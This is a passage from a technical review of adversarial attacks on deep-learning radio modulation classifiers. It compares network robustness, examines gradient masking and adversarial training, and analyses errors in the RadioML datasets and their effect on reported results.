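| VT-CNN2 | −15 dB | 32.4 | 30.4 | 27.8 | 21.4 |
| ResNet | none | 60.8 | 24.6 | 17.7 | 10.6 |
| ResNet | −20 dB | 36.1 | 34.2 | 32.5 | 28.6 |
| ResNet | −15 dB | 31.2 | 30.5 | 30.0 | 28.1 |

With ordinary training, the ResNet does best at every perturbation power. At a PSR of −20 dB it keeps 29% of its clean accuracy, compared with 11% for VT-CNN2. Its lead widens if noise enters after the attacker has computed the perturbation, as it would in a receiver. Adding noise 20 dB below the signal raised the ResNet's accuracy at the same PSR from 17.7% to 25.1%, but VT-CNN2's only from 5.1% to 6.9%.

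In their other 2021 study, Maroto and colleagues found the opposite order on simpler data. They simulated signals with only Gaussian noise, at an SNR of 20 dB, and trained both networks to tell four modulations apart. Both were 100% accurate without an attack. Under PGD at a PSR of −20 dB, VT-CNN2 scored 48.5% and the ResNet 27.9%, where guessing would give 25%. A classifier built on higher-order cumulants, hand-designed statistics used before neural networks, fell from 97.7% to 25.0%, the same as guessing.

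The number of modulations had a larger effect than the network. On all 16 digital modulations with the same kind of noise, VT-CNN2 again had 100% accuracy without an attack, but 4.8% under attack at −20 dB, a tenth of its accuracy on four modulations. With fewer modulations, the regions that the classifier assigns to them can lie farther apart, and an attacker has fewer wrong labels to aim for. Comparing one network's robust accuracy on 2016.10a, which has 11 modulations, with another's on 2018.01A, which has 24, therefore doesn't show which network is more robust.

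The evidence on recurrent networks is thinner and comes mostly from perturbations computed on a substitute network. *Black-box Adversarial ML Attack on Modulation Classification* (2019) reports that such perturbations reduced the performance of both a convolutional network and an LSTM by 60%.

Sahay, Brinton and Love (2021), in *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, compared convolutional, recurrent and hybrid networks when the attacker's substitute classifier used a different form of the signal. The recurrent and hybrid networks held up best against perturbations computed on frequency-domain classifiers, while the convolutional network did best against those computed on time samples.

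Researchers disagree about how well attacks transfer between networks. Sadeghi and Larsson's substitute attack worked about as well on VT-CNN2 as a direct one. *Mitigating Adversarial Interference in Deep Learning-based Wireless Signal Classification Receivers*, from Purdue University, reports that attacks do not transfer between architectures, with accuracy gains of up to 75%. Zhang and colleagues' results for transformers fall in between. At a PNR of −10 dB, an undefended transformer kept about 63% accuracy under PGD perturbations from a smaller substitute and about 37% under a direct attack. Attack power and the similarity of the two networks probably both affect transfer, so each finding may hold under its own conditions.

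The form of the input can also change the result. Aristodemou, Lambotharan and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Deep Learning architectures and features for Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, found that accuracy under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) improved with phase as an input feature and with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network during training. The gain from phase may be partly due to FGSM taking only one step. The derivative of phase with respect to I is −Q/(I² + Q²), which is very large when the amplitude is small, so the gradient at the starting point poorly predicts the effect of a whole step.

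### How a weak attack makes a network look robust

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, so a design looks more robust than it is when an attack happens to work badly on it. This happens in three main ways.

Gradient masking occurs when the gradient gives the attacker little useful direction, even though a weak perturbation would still work. With the usual training loss, the gradient with respect to the correct label's score equals the predicted probability of that label minus 1. If the network is 99.9999% confident, this gradient is almost zero, even when the signal is close to the boundary with another label. Steps that round, delete or reject parts of the signal have the same effect, because they have no useful gradient.

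An iterative attack can also stop too early. Ten steps of 0.001 change each input value by at most 0.01, even if the researcher has set a higher limit. An attacker may also compute the perturbation for the classifier alone, even though the defence will alter the signal before it reaches the classifier.

A one-step attack can make a defence look stronger than it is, as happened with the rejection system built on VT-CNN2. In their earlier work on the system, Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to produce a wrong label with enough confidence to avoid rejection. But they took only one step, and the gradient of the system's decision rule shrinks exponentially as a window moves away from the training examples. When the same group used PGD at a PNR of 0 dB in the indicator-token experiments, almost every window got past the system. With the one-step method at the same power, only 58% to 73%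 got past the four comparison systems.

The distilled transformer's robustness is probably real, though a PGD attack with longer steps might reduce it. Its loss gradient has an average norm of 0.015, compared with 0.066 for the network with ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues take the smaller gradient as a sign of a smoother, more robust network, but overconfidence would also shrink it. Their PGD attack moves by a fixed multiple of the raw gradient, so its later steps against the distilled network could be about a quarter as long as those against the ordinary one. If gradient masking were severe, perturbations from another network would do more harm than direct ones. But direct PGD perturbations did more harm, leaving about 63% accuracy at a PNR of −10 dB, compared with 80% for those from a small substitute.

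There is more doubt about the indicator token. The attack has to avoid the alarm as well as change the label, and Zhang and colleagues describe its PGD version inconsistently. Their algorithm increases the loss for the label "attacked", which steers the window away from the alarm, but in their text the label is "clean", which would steer it towards the alarm. The algorithm also computes every gradient at the original window, which would remove the advantage of repeated steps. The code probably recomputes the gradient, since PGD did far more harm than the one-step attack, but the 32% escape rate needs an independent test.

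*Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defended a hybrid of convolutional and LSTM layers on 2016.10a, at SNRs above 7 dB. A detector first checks for an attack. The defence then deletes the sample positions that contribute most to wrong answers, and a retrained classifier labels the rest. At the highest attack setting, ε = 0.1, the defence raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points for FGSM, 34 for PGD and 51 for the basic iterative method, which repeats small FGSM steps, compared with the undefended network.

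However, the two iterative attacks could not use all the power that the setting allows. The basic iterative method took ten steps of 0.004, and PGD started from a random change of up to 0.03 and took ten steps of 0.001, so each could change a value by at most 0.04. Both were at least 8 dB weaker than FGSM, which changes every value by the full 0.1. The attacks that Dong and colleagues describe also target only the classifier, and the defender has labelled examples of signals that went through the same attack. These results cannot show whether the hybrid is harder to fool than a purely convolutional or recurrent network.

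The clearest warning sign that an attack may not have targeted the whole system is in the 2026 denoising experiment by Liu and colleagues. They passed windows from 2018.01A, at an SNR of 10 dB, through a transformer that removes perturbations, then classified them with a ResNet. At the strongest denoising setting, accuracy was 37.7% on clean windows but 39.0% under PGD with ε = 0.1. An attack on the whole system should not make it more accurate. The attacker probably computed the perturbations for the ResNet alone, and the denoiser then removed much of them.

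At the setting Liu and colleagues chose for their main comparison, clean accuracy was 70.0%. Accuracy fell to 42.3% under plain PGD and 34.6% under a variant with momentum. AutoAttack, a package that includes two improved versions of PGD, should lower accuracy at least as much as plain PGD, but accuracy under it was 46.7%. Doubling ε to 0.2 quadruples the allowed power, yet accuracy under PGD only fell to 37.1%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the denoiser beats adversarial training, but the comparison is uneven if the attacks took account of one defence and not the other.

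Yang and Sahay's defence averages the outputs of several convolutional networks. Their formula for the attack takes a single step using the gradient of one network, whereas an attacker who knew the whole ensemble would use the gradient of the averaged output.

*Audio-Visual Event Recognition through the lens of Adversary* (2020) reports that a ResNet for audio classification lost less accuracy than networks with recurrent or attention layers, and conjectures that skip connections mask the gradient. That could help explain the ResNet's lead over VT-CNN2 on 2018.01A. But the lead disappeared on the four-modulation data under the same attack, which suggests that the data matter at least as much. Applying perturbations computed on one network to the other would test directly for gradient masking.

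### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training chooses the network's weights θ to minimise the loss after the worst perturbation the attacker could add:

minimise over θ the average of max L(x + δ), with δ no stronger than a fixed limit

Researchers approximate the inner maximum with a few attack steps on every training window and must repeat them whenever the weights change, which takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues needed 14.7 hours on one graphics card to fine-tune their ResNet this way, compared with 1.2 hours to train their denoiser.

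On clean signals from 2018.01A, the ResNet leads VT-CNN2 by 15.6 points with ordinary training but trails by about one after both train adversarially at a PSR of −20 dB. Under attack, the adversarially trained ResNet stays ahead, by 7 points at −20 dB and 15 at −15 dB. Training with stronger perturbations helps VT-CNN2 against strong attacks but makes the ResNet worse in every column of the table, even against attacks of the strength it trained on. Maroto and colleagues attribute the ResNet's decline to overfitting.

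Training at −20 dB lowers the clean accuracy of the ResNet, the better network, by 24.7 points and raises its accuracy under an attack of that strength by 14.8 points. This would improve a receiver's overall accuracy only if attackers perturbed more than about 63% of the signals it classified. For VT-CNN2, which has less clean accuracy to lose, the threshold is about 29%.

Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable for any architecture. On 2016.10a, VT-CNN2 could no longer tell 16QAM from 64QAM after adversarial training at −20 dB. Maroto and colleagues argue that a perturbation of this strength can turn one into the other, so even the best possible defence could only guess between them. This is plausible, because moving every 16QAM symbol halfway to its nearest 64QAM point, with both constellations at equal power, takes a PSR of about −20 dB. A classifier that can only guess between two of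 the eleven modulations cannot exceed 91% accuracy on the whole dataset, even if it makes no other mistakes.

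## Flaws in the RadioML datasets and their effect on robustness results

Attack results on RadioML depend on the data as well as on the networks, and the data contain errors. O'Shea and West published the program that generates RadioML 2016.10a so that other people could vet and improve it. Sathyanarayanan (2024), in *Characterization of intended and unintended RF emissions*, reports what Venkatesh Sathyanarayanan, Peter Gerstoft and Aly El Gamal found when they did so. They listed six mistakes in the code, corrected them, and released a new dataset called RML22. The mistakes concern:

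- the noise level
- the frequency and sample-rate offsets
- the multipath fading
- the order in which the simulated effects act on the signal
- the sound recording behind the analogue classes
- the size of the frequency shift in GFSK

The three researchers measured clean accuracy on the old and new data but did not test any attacks. The effect of each mistake on robust accuracy therefore has to be calculated or measured in other experiments.

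### Noise levels and the SNR labels

GNU Radio's noise block takes a standard deviation σ as its input, and the noise power is σ². For a signal of power 1, a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of L dB requires a noise power of 10^(−L/10), so σ should be 10^(−L/20). The 2016 code sets σ to 10^(−L/10), the formula for the power, so the noise power is 10^(−2L/10) and the real SNR is 2L dB. Windows labelled 10 dB have an SNR of 20 dB, and those labelled −20 dB have an SNR of −40 dB. Only the 0 dB labels are correct. This doubling is exact if the clean signal has power 1, as Sathyanarayanan assumes.

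Correcting the labels would not change a network's average accuracy on the file, but the average covers a different SNR range than the labels indicate. Accuracy rises steeply between the labels −8 and 0 dB, which correspond to true SNRs of −16 and 0 dB. The windows labelled −12 dB or lower, a quarter of the dataset, have a true SNR of −24 dB or less, where no network does much better than guessing. If the true SNRs had matched the labels, the file would not contain these windows, and every published average would be higher.

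Robustness figures are more seriously affected, because researchers use the labels to set the power of their attacks. The usual formula gives the perturbation a share PNR/(SNR + 1) of the window's energy, where PNR is the perturbation-to-noise ratio. If the label is 10 dB and the PNR is 0 dB, the perturbation gets 1/11 of the energy. But the real SNR is 20 dB, so the noise has only 1/101 of the energy. The perturbation therefore has 9.2 times the energy of the noise, and the real PNR is 9.6 dB.

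At a label of 10 dB, the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is almost unaffected. The signal makes up nearly all of the window's energy whether the SNR is 10 or 20 dB, so a reported PSR of −10 dB is really −10.4 dB. At negative labels, the PSR has the larger error. At a label of −10 dB, the window is nearly all noise whether the SNR is −10 or −20 dB, so the PNR is about right, but a perturbation with a reported PSR of −10 dB actually has 92% of the signal's power.

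This changes how to read the attack on VT-CNN2 that Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues ran on windows labelled 10 dB. The perturbation that cut average accuracy to 7% was almost 10 dB stronger than the actual noise. A perturbation as strong as the actual noise would be close to the one they list at −10 dB relative to the labelled noise, which left accuracy at 43%. Most of the damage at this label therefore came from perturbations that were perceptible by Sadeghi and Larsson's criterion. It remains true that a perturbation with a tenth of the signal's power defeats the network.

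Other defence papers have the same problem. *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (2024) tests VT-CNN2 on 1,000 windows labelled 10 dB and gives the attack's strength as a PNR. If its conversion uses the labels, each PNR is about 9.6 dB too low.

### Noise inside the signal's band

Even a correct SNR label includes noise from the whole sampled band, but a PSK, QAM or PAM signal in 2016.10a occupies only about 17% of that band. The SNR within the signal's band is therefore about 7.7 dB higher than the SNR over the whole band (10·log₁₀(1/0.17)).

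The same correction applies to a perturbation that is as strong as the noise by the usual measure but has all of its power in the signal's band. An analyst who filters the recording to that band, as a conventional receiver does, would see the perturbation clearly.

The table combines both corrections for a perturbation that a paper reports at a PNR of 0 dB. All values are in dB.

| SNR label | Real SNR, whole band | Real SNR, signal's band | Real PNR, whole band | Real PNR if the perturbation stays in the signal's band |
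|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −20 | −12.3 | −0.4 | 7.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 7.7 | 0 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 20 | 27.7 | 9.6 | 17.4 |
| 18 | 36 | 43.7 | 17.9 | 25.7 |

Attack algorithms do not normally confine a perturbation to the signal's band, so the real figure usually lies between those in the last two columns. A receiver that filters its input first would remove any part of the perturbation outside the band, and with it some of the attack's effect.

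The correction depends on the number of samples per symbol. *Distributed Deep Learning Models for Wireless Signal Classification with Low-Cost Spectrum Sensors* gives 4 for 2016.10a, which would make the correction 4.7 dB. RML22 uses 2, so its signals fill two-thirds of the band and the correction is only 1.7 dB. A PNR of 0 dB is thus a much weaker attack on RML22 than on 2016.10a, even before accounting for the labelling error.

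An experiment by Burns, Martin and colleagues in *Synthetic Wireless Signal Generation for Neural Network Algorithms* suggests how much such differences matter for clean accuracy. They generated four modulations in both GNU Radio and MATLAB. The GNU Radio signals had several samples per symbol and smooth transitions between symbols, while the MATLAB signals were bare constellation points. At an SNR of 0 dB, a fully connected network scored 99% on the GNU Radio signals and 42% on the MATLAB ones. They suspect that the smooth transitions help the network. Oversampling probably explains part of the gap too. With one sample per symbol, all of the noise falls in the signal's band, but with several, a network can learn to filter some of it out.

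### Frequency and sample-rate offsets

The 2016 generator caps the frequency offset at 500 Hz, but the offset starts each stream at zero and drifts in tiny random steps. After n samples, its standard deviation is 0.01·√n Hz. Even at the end of the longest streams, which have 80,000 samples, the offset is almost always within three standard deviations of zero, or 8.5 Hz. (Sathyanarayanan gives 6 Hz, but the formula yields 8.5.) Three standard deviations would reach 500 Hz only after about 278 million samples.

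A carrier-frequency offset of 500 Hz would rotate a constellation by 115 degrees during a 0.64-millisecond window, but one of 8.5 Hz rotates it by 2 degrees. The sample-rate offset is generated the same way and is just as small. The generator also does not give each window a random carrier phase, whereas RML22 draws a random starting offset and phase for every window.

The effect on clean accuracy seems to be small. A network that Sathyanarayanan trained on 2016 data scored 64% on test signals with realistic offsets and 63% on signals with no impairments. One likely reason is that the phase accumulates along a stream. A frequency offset of a few hertz can rotate the constellation by half a circle or more over 0.4 seconds, so windows from different parts of the stream have different phases. A network trained only on unimpaired signals, however, fell from 100% to 38% on signals with the offsets.

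The missing rotation probably makes universal attacks somewhat more effective on 2016.10a than they would be on signals with the intended offsets, because a universal perturbation is one fixed waveform for all windows and cannot stay aligned with constellations that rotate at different rates. This does not apply to an attacker who computes a new perturbation for each stored window, since that window's rotation is already in the data. The offset that weakened the attack of Flowers and colleagues was 0.1% of the sample rate, while the largest offsets in 2016.10a are about 0.004%.

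Sathyanarayanan also argues that the gains in clean accuracy published for two designs should be re-examined, because the designs use attention to estimate and undo clock errors and the data contain almost none. Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux avoided the problem by building their own dataset with an added frequency offset, so that they could measure its effect separately. *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks*, from July 2026, still lists frequency and timing offsets among the effects that make the RadioML data realistic.

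### One fading channel, repeated

Fading should vary from window to window because real signals reach a receiver over many different paths. But analysis of the code shows that the generator gives the channel block the same random seed for each new stream, so every stream goes through the same sequence of fading. RML22 fixes this by changing the seed for each stream.

Sathyanarayanan concludes that the data contain an almost static channel with a direct path instead of the intended range of fading, arguing that a user moving at 0.33 metres per second covers only 6 centimetres during a stream. The user would actually cover 13 centimetres in the stream's 0.4 seconds, more than a third of the wavelength, so the scattered part of the signal can change noticeably. However, that part has only a fifth of the power, and the repetition remains at any speed.

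To test how far a network can exploit a simulated channel, Burns and colleagues passed signals in four modulations through a different GNU Radio channel block. They lowered the SNR to −40 dB, where the noise is 10,000 times as powerful as the signal, and their networks still identified the modulation more than 95% of the time. When they removed the channel block and added the noise separately, accuracy fell to about 25%, which is chance for four classes. They concluded that the networks had recognised the block's distortions.

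Networks do not seem to exploit the repeated channel in 2016.10a, at least at the lowest SNRs. The windows labelled −20 dB have a real SNR of −40 dB, and no network does better than guessing on them. The repeated channel could still help at higher SNRs, where a network can learn to undo one particular set of echoes instead of coping with echoes in general. The loss of clean accuracy also looks modest, since the network trained on 2016 data scored 60% on signals with varied fading, 3 points less than on clean signals.

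The repetition helps an attacker. Sadeghi and Larsson trained a substitute network on the same data as their target, so both networks learned from the same channel. An attacker elsewhere would have to train on signals that took a different path. The success of their transferred perturbation is therefore weaker evidence of what a distant attacker could do than the term "black-box" suggests.

A smaller flaw is that the 2016 code applies the frequency offset before the fading, whereas a real receiver's oscillator shifts the frequency after the signal has travelled. The equations in the analysis show that the signal shifts once and the channel's frequency response shifts relative to it, although Sathyanarayanan claims that the offset doubles. With offsets below 10 Hz, the order of the effects makes a negligible difference.

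### Silence in the speech source

The source audio for the three analogue modulations is a 53-minute podcast with about 140 million samples, but the generator restarts it for every stream and uses only the first 10,000 samples, or 0.23 seconds. Sathyanarayanan plotted these samples and found almost no sound, because they come before the episode begins.

Networks were already known to confuse wideband FM with double-sideband AM because of pauses in the speech. The error analysis shows that practically all windows of the two classes come from a single pause. This limits clean accuracy to 91%, unless small traces of sound or noise in the recording help distinguish the two classes.

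The ceiling also applies under attack, and the attack figures for these classes are a poor measure of the networks' robustness. Where two classes have nearly identical signals, the boundary between them runs through the data, and almost any perturbation can move a window across it. These figures therefore include errors that the data would have caused anyway. The VT-CNN2 results of Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues leave out wideband FM but include double-sideband AM. The 2019 attack study that dropped all three analogue classes avoided the problem.

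Correct audio does not fully remove the confusion. In the RML22 tests at SNRs above −5 dB, the network identified 98% of double-sideband AM windows but only 71% of wideband FM windows. It labelled 24% of the wideband FM windows as AM. Real speech also has pauses, and a 128-sample window can easily fall in one.

Single-sideband AM may be more seriously flawed. Its standard form suppresses the carrier, so a silent source leaves nothing to transmit. If the generator works that way, the windows of this class contain only noise. Sathyanarayanan does not analyse the class, and neither RML22 nor RadioML 2016.10b includes it. A network that learned to label pure noise as single-sideband AM would tend to give very weak signals of every kind the same label. A perturbation-to-signal ratio would also be meaningless for windows without a signal. Reporting results with and without the class would show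 how much it affects attacks on 2016.10a networks.

### The GFSK frequency shift

The modulation index of GFSK is the phase change over one symbol divided by 180 degrees. Sathyanarayanan cites an index of 0.5 for Bluetooth, which is 90 degrees per symbol. The generator sets a "sensitivity" of 0.1, which the analysis divides by π to get an index of 0.03. The phase would then change by less than 6 degrees per symbol, making the signal close to an unmodulated carrier.

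The conversion is doubtful because the analysis also defines sensitivity as 2π times the frequency deviation divided by the sample rate, which is the phase change per sample. At 8 samples per symbol, a sensitivity of 0.1 changes the phase by 0.8 radians (46 degrees) per symbol, which gives a modulation index of about 0.25. Networks do not generally confuse GFSK with the bare carriers in 2016.10a, which also fits the larger index. By the same calculation, the corrected sensitivity of 1.57 in RML22 changes the phase by half a turn per symbol at 2 samples per symbol and by two full turns at 8.

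The two datasets' versions of GFSK are certainly different, because a network trained on the 2016 data recognised none of the GFSK windows in RML22, while one trained on RML22 recognised all of them. This does not establish which version is closer to a real transmitter. A robustness figure for GFSK on either dataset, such as VT-CNN2's 74.5% at a PSR of −20 dB, applies only to the frequency shift used in that dataset.

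### Parameters that never vary

Some of the datasets' weaknesses come from design choices rather than mistakes. O'Shea and West gave all digital modulations the same symbol rate, so a network trained on them becomes specialized to that rate. In the RML22 study, a network trained on signals with 2 samples per symbol did no better than guessing on signals with 8, and vice versa. Accuracy also depended on the maximum frequency offset, the speed of movement and the signal's bandwidth.

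RML22 bases its settings on cellular standards. It uses LTE's symbol time of 66.67 microseconds, a sample rate of 30 kHz, and a standard urban fading model with Doppler shifts of up to 70 Hz. These settings are realistic for one type of link, but they are fixed, and Sathyanarayanan advises choosing parameters to match the conditions in which a classifier will work.

A network can also use the transmitted message to identify the modulation. The three researchers trained the same network on digital signals that carried random bits and on others that carried plain Shakespeare. Average accuracy was 61% with random bits and 73% with Shakespeare. A network trained on Shakespeare also reached 73% on Sherlock Holmes, so it had learned patterns of English text, which a real link would scramble or encrypt. The 2016 data should be free of this effect if the scrambling that O'Shea and West describe works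 properly. The effect matters to anyone who builds a replacement dataset, because an attack on a network that had learned these patterns would partly target them.

### Windows that share a stream

Researchers usually split the windows at random, as *HFEMCNet* does, so windows from one stream can end up in both the training and test sets. These windows share a channel and possibly some samples. This leakage can raise test scores without improving the network's performance on new signals.

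The error analysis confirms the random cutting but does not measure the leakage. Some leakage must occur for wideband FM and double-sideband AM. Their 0.23 seconds of audio give about 45,000 samples at the generator's sample rate of 200 kHz, enough for 354 separate windows. Each class needs 1,000 windows at every SNR label, so the same moments of audio must recur two or three times at each label, and again at all the others. Since the audio is nearly silent, a network gains little from memorizing it. The extent of the overlap in the digital classes is unknown.

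Leakage would affect robust accuracy most in networks that memorise their training data. Adversarial training is prone to such memorisation, as the overfitting of Maroto and colleagues' ResNet suggests. Their paper *SafeAMC* split the 2016.10a windows into 70% for training and 30% for testing, and took its validation windows from the same pool. The cleanest remedy is to keep all windows from a stream in the same set, but this requires running the generator again because the published file labels windows only by modulation and SNR.

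### What is known about the 2018 file

DeepSig has not released the program that generated RadioML 2018.01A, so nobody outside the company can check the dataset in the same way, and Sathyanarayanan therefore left it out of the analysis. The errors in the 2016 code do not necessarily carry over, because the 2018 simulation draws new channel conditions for each window.

Chad Spooner, a signal-processing researcher who publishes datasets and critiques on the CSP Blog, has independently examined the 2018 RadioML dataset. Snoap, Popescu and Spooner (2023) compared it with a dataset from the blog in *On Deep Learning Classification of Digitally Modulated Signals Using Raw I/Q Data*. They describe the 2018 labels as total SNR, whereas Spooner's labels give in-band SNR. The two measures differ by about 8 dB for Spooner's signals, so a network's accuracies at a labeled SNR of 10 dB are not directly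 comparable between the two datasets.

This reading also explains why networks can separate 16PSK from 32PSK at a label of 10 dB, which would be impossible under the 2017 study's definition of SNR. If the labels are total SNR and there are 8 samples per symbol, a label of 10 dB corresponds to 19 dB by the 2017 definition. Noise then scatters each symbol's phase by only about 4.5 degrees instead of 13, and 128 symbols are plenty to tell the two modulations apart.

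Snoap and colleagues' broader criticism is that a network trained on raw samples learns the peculiarities of one dataset instead of the features that define a modulation. Their networks did well on the dataset they were trained on but failed on the other, where those trained on the 2018 file were right only about a fifth of the time.

Users of the 2018 file have also reported that the list of class names distributed with it is in a different order from the labels. This does not affect overall clean or robust accuracy, because a network learns label positions, not names. It can, however, invalidate results for individual modulations. A researcher who uses the wrong list might report that an attack hides QPSK when the attacked signals had a different modulation, or select a subset of "easy" modulations that contains hard ones. Plotting a few high-SNR windows from each class is enough to reveal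 the mismatch.

### How much the corrections change clean accuracy

Sathyanarayanan, Gerstoft and El Gamal trained the same small convolutional network, with 117,739 parameters, once on the 2016 data and once on RML22. They tested both versions on RML22 and on simpler sets with one impairment each, all at 8 samples per symbol. The table gives accuracy in percent. For test signals that contain noise, the accuracy is averaged over all SNRs.

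| Training data | No impairments | Noise only | Offsets only | Fading only | All impairments (RML22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 data | 63 | 38 | 64 | 60 | 44 |
| RML22 | 87 | 56 | 87 | 86 | 67 |

The network trained on RML22 has an advantage in this comparison because all of the test sets come from the RML22 generator. The three researchers present the 23-point gap in the last column as the benefit of corrected data, but a fair comparison would need test signals from a third source. They name tests on real recordings as future work.

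The gap is about as large on signals without impairments as on signals with all of them, so errors in the offsets and fading cannot be its main cause. At SNRs above −5 dB, the network trained on 2016 data was 100 points worse on GFSK and 65 points worse on each of wideband FM and double-sideband AM. These three of the ten classes lower the average by 23 points. The PSK and QAM classes, which the offsets should affect most, were only 6 points worse and lower it by another 3. Most of the measured harm to clean accuracy therefore comes from the silent audio and the difference in GFSK.

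### An attack on RML22

Jameel, Mohamed and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Subsampling in the Presence of an Adversarial Actor*, attacked a ResNet trained on data from the RML22 generator. They produced 1,260,000 windows of ten modulations and used half of them for testing. Their attack was a version of the Carlini and Wagner method that limits the largest change to any sample. They capped the perturbation's power at the noise power, for a PNR of 0 dB.

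At an SNR of 16 dB, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 91.3%. The loss was much larger on 2016.10a, where a perturbation at a reported PNR of 0 dB and a labeled SNR of 10 dB cut VT-CNN2's accuracy to 7%. Part of the difference comes from the SNR labels. At a true SNR of 16 dB, a perturbation with the same power as the noise has a PSR of −16 dB. The perturbation in the 2016.10a test had a PSR of about −10 dB, or almost four times as much power relative to the signal.

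The power difference does not explain everything, because VT-CNN2 kept only 43% at a PSR of −20 dB, which is a weaker perturbation than the one used on RML22. The networks also differ, and an RML22 window holds 64 symbols instead of 16. Jameel and colleagues describe the quantity their attack optimises both as the softmax output and as the raw score before softmax. If it was the softmax output, gradient masking could have weakened the attack, and the 91.3% would overstate the network's robustness.

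They mainly asked whether subsampling protects a classifier. A subsampler keeps only some of the samples in each window, here 64 of 128, and a second network can choose which ones. The table gives accuracy in percent at 16 dB.

| Classifier input | No attack | Attacker guesses the subsampler | Attacker knows the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 samples | 98.4 | – | 91.3 |
| 64 samples chosen by a ResNet | 94.2 | 91.1 | 88.4 |

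Jameel and colleagues conclude that subsampling makes the classifier more robust because its accuracy drops less under attack, by 5.8 points instead of 7.1 when the attacker knows everything. But the subsampled classifier is less accurate both before and after the attack, ending at 88.4% compared with 91.3% for the classifier that uses all of the samples. An operator who faces an informed attacker would do better with all of the samples. If the choice of samples stays secret, the two classifiers are about equally accurate under attack, and the subsampled one needs less computation.

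In the comparison of five ways of choosing samples, the rankings depended on whether the attacker knew the method. Averaged over SNRs from 0 to 20 dB and three subsampling rates, taking samples at even intervals lost 3.9% of its accuracy to an attacker who had to guess the method, the second-smallest loss after the ResNet's 3.3%. Against an attacker who knew the method, it lost 11.6%, the most of the five, while the ResNet again lost the least, at 8.6%.

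### Can a flawed benchmark still rank methods?

People who defend RadioML usually argue that its errors affect every method alike, so a better network or defence against attack still ranks higher. O'Shea and West wanted a shared dataset for such comparisons, but they also planned to release new datasets once or twice a year as needs changed, and this did not happen.

The defence holds for some of the errors. At a single SNR label, the wrong noise level shifts the power axis equally for every network, so it does not change which network has the higher robust accuracy at a given perturbation. Averaging over labels can change the ranking, because a quarter of the averaged windows are too weak for any method to classify and the real SNRs are further apart than the labels suggest. The silent audio lowers the maximum accuracy of every network, but a lead of one or two points could come from how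 the networks happen to guess between two identical classes.

Comparisons on RadioML data fail for methods that address an effect the data lack. A network that corrects frequency offsets has little to correct in windows with almost no offset, and a defence that relies on varied fading cannot work when the channel repeats. A network that memorises the repeated channel may score higher than one that would perform better on a new channel.

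*Large Scale Radio Frequency Signal Classification* (2022) gives direct evidence that the benchmark has trouble ranking networks on clean signals. The paper trained EfficientNets, a family of image-recognition networks that comes in several sizes, on the 2018 file. A larger version did about as well as a smaller one, which the paper attributes to the limited complexity of the signals. The benchmark may therefore hide differences between networks that would appear on harder data.

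The RML22 attack results also cannot show whether the ranking of networks on 2016.10a would survive correction of the dataset, because Jameel and colleagues tested only one classifier, and only on RML22. A proper test would run the same networks on both datasets, with the same attack at the same true power, and compare the rankings. The nearest comparison is the pair of studies by Maroto and colleagues, in which the ResNet and VT-CNN2 swapped ranks between the 2018 file and simpler signals.

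Besides rankings, readers take claims about absolute quantities from these papers, for example that a perturbation is weaker than the noise or that a classifier keeps a certain accuracy at 10 dB. The labelling error changes the figures behind these claims, and comparing the methods fairly does not correct them.

### DeepSig's advice and the replacements

DeepSig once promoted the datasets for original research and direct comparison with earlier work, and called the 2018 file "heavily validated". It now limits them to "historical and educational usage", offers no support for them and does not recommend using them with OmniSIG, its signal-recognition product. It advises researchers and engineers to build their own datasets from real data.

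That advice is easier to follow for accuracy tests than for attack studies. An attacker's power is easy to state when the signal and noise are known separately, but a recording contains only their sum. It also lacks the transmitted symbols unless the researchers sent the signal themselves. Maroto and colleagues needed those symbols for part of their work, so they simulated their own set of 16 modulations with 10,000 windows each and controlled every parameter.

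Others have also stopped relying on RadioML for particular questions. PNNL, a US national laboratory, wanted networks that estimate properties of a signal and its channel. It wrote its own simulator after finding that the most commonly used open radio dataset either lacked most of the effects it wanted to measure or did not label them. RML22 also has gaps, leaving out unequal gain in the I and Q paths, leakage from the receiver's oscillator, and distortion in the power amplifier.

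Newer tools fill some of these gaps. *TorchSig 2.0* (Mullins et al., 2025) describes a generator that adds phase noise and amplifier distortion, rounds samples to a limited number of levels, and lets users set the ranges of frequencies, bandwidths and burst lengths. Researchers who use it to study attacks can draw these values at random and publish the settings with their results, so that others can check the noise level before comparing perturbations with it.

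## Performance on signals from other simulators and real radios

Test scores on RadioML come from windows that the same program generated as the training windows. A receiver in use meets signals from other transmitters, channels and hardware. Domain shift is the difference between a classifier's training signals and the signals it later meets. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DKDNet*, write the received signal in any one domain as

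x(t) = a · e^(j(φ − 2πΔf·t)) · [s(t − Δt) ∗ h(t)] + n(t)

Here s is the transmitted waveform, h is the set of echoes that the channel adds (∗ means summing the delayed copies), n is noise, a is the amplitude, φ is the phase, Δf is the frequency offset and Δt is the timing offset. Two domains with the same modulations can still differ in how any of these quantities vary, and in the waveform s, which depends on the symbol rate and the pulse shape.

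Researchers test for domain shift with signals from a second simulator, recordings of laboratory radios, or signals from transmitters they do not control. Testing on a second simulator shows whether a network has learned features specific to the first. Laboratory radios add real hardware, but the researchers still choose every setting. Signals from uncontrolled transmitters are the hardest to label and the most similar to those a monitoring receiver picks up.

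### Another simulator

In 2023 Snoap and colleagues trained a ResNet and a plain convolutional network separately on RadioML 2018.01A and on simulated signals from the CSP Blog. The two datasets share six modulations: BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK, 16QAM, 64QAM and 256QAM, so random guessing among them would be 16.7% accurate. The blog's signals are 32,768 samples long, so they cut each one into 32 windows of 1,024 samples to match RadioML.

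On the blog's signals, the accuracy of the networks trained on RadioML stayed at about 20% at every signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Noise cannot explain this, because their SNR over the whole sampled band is roughly −8 to 5 dB, and the accuracy of classifiers tested on RadioML itself rises steeply over that range.

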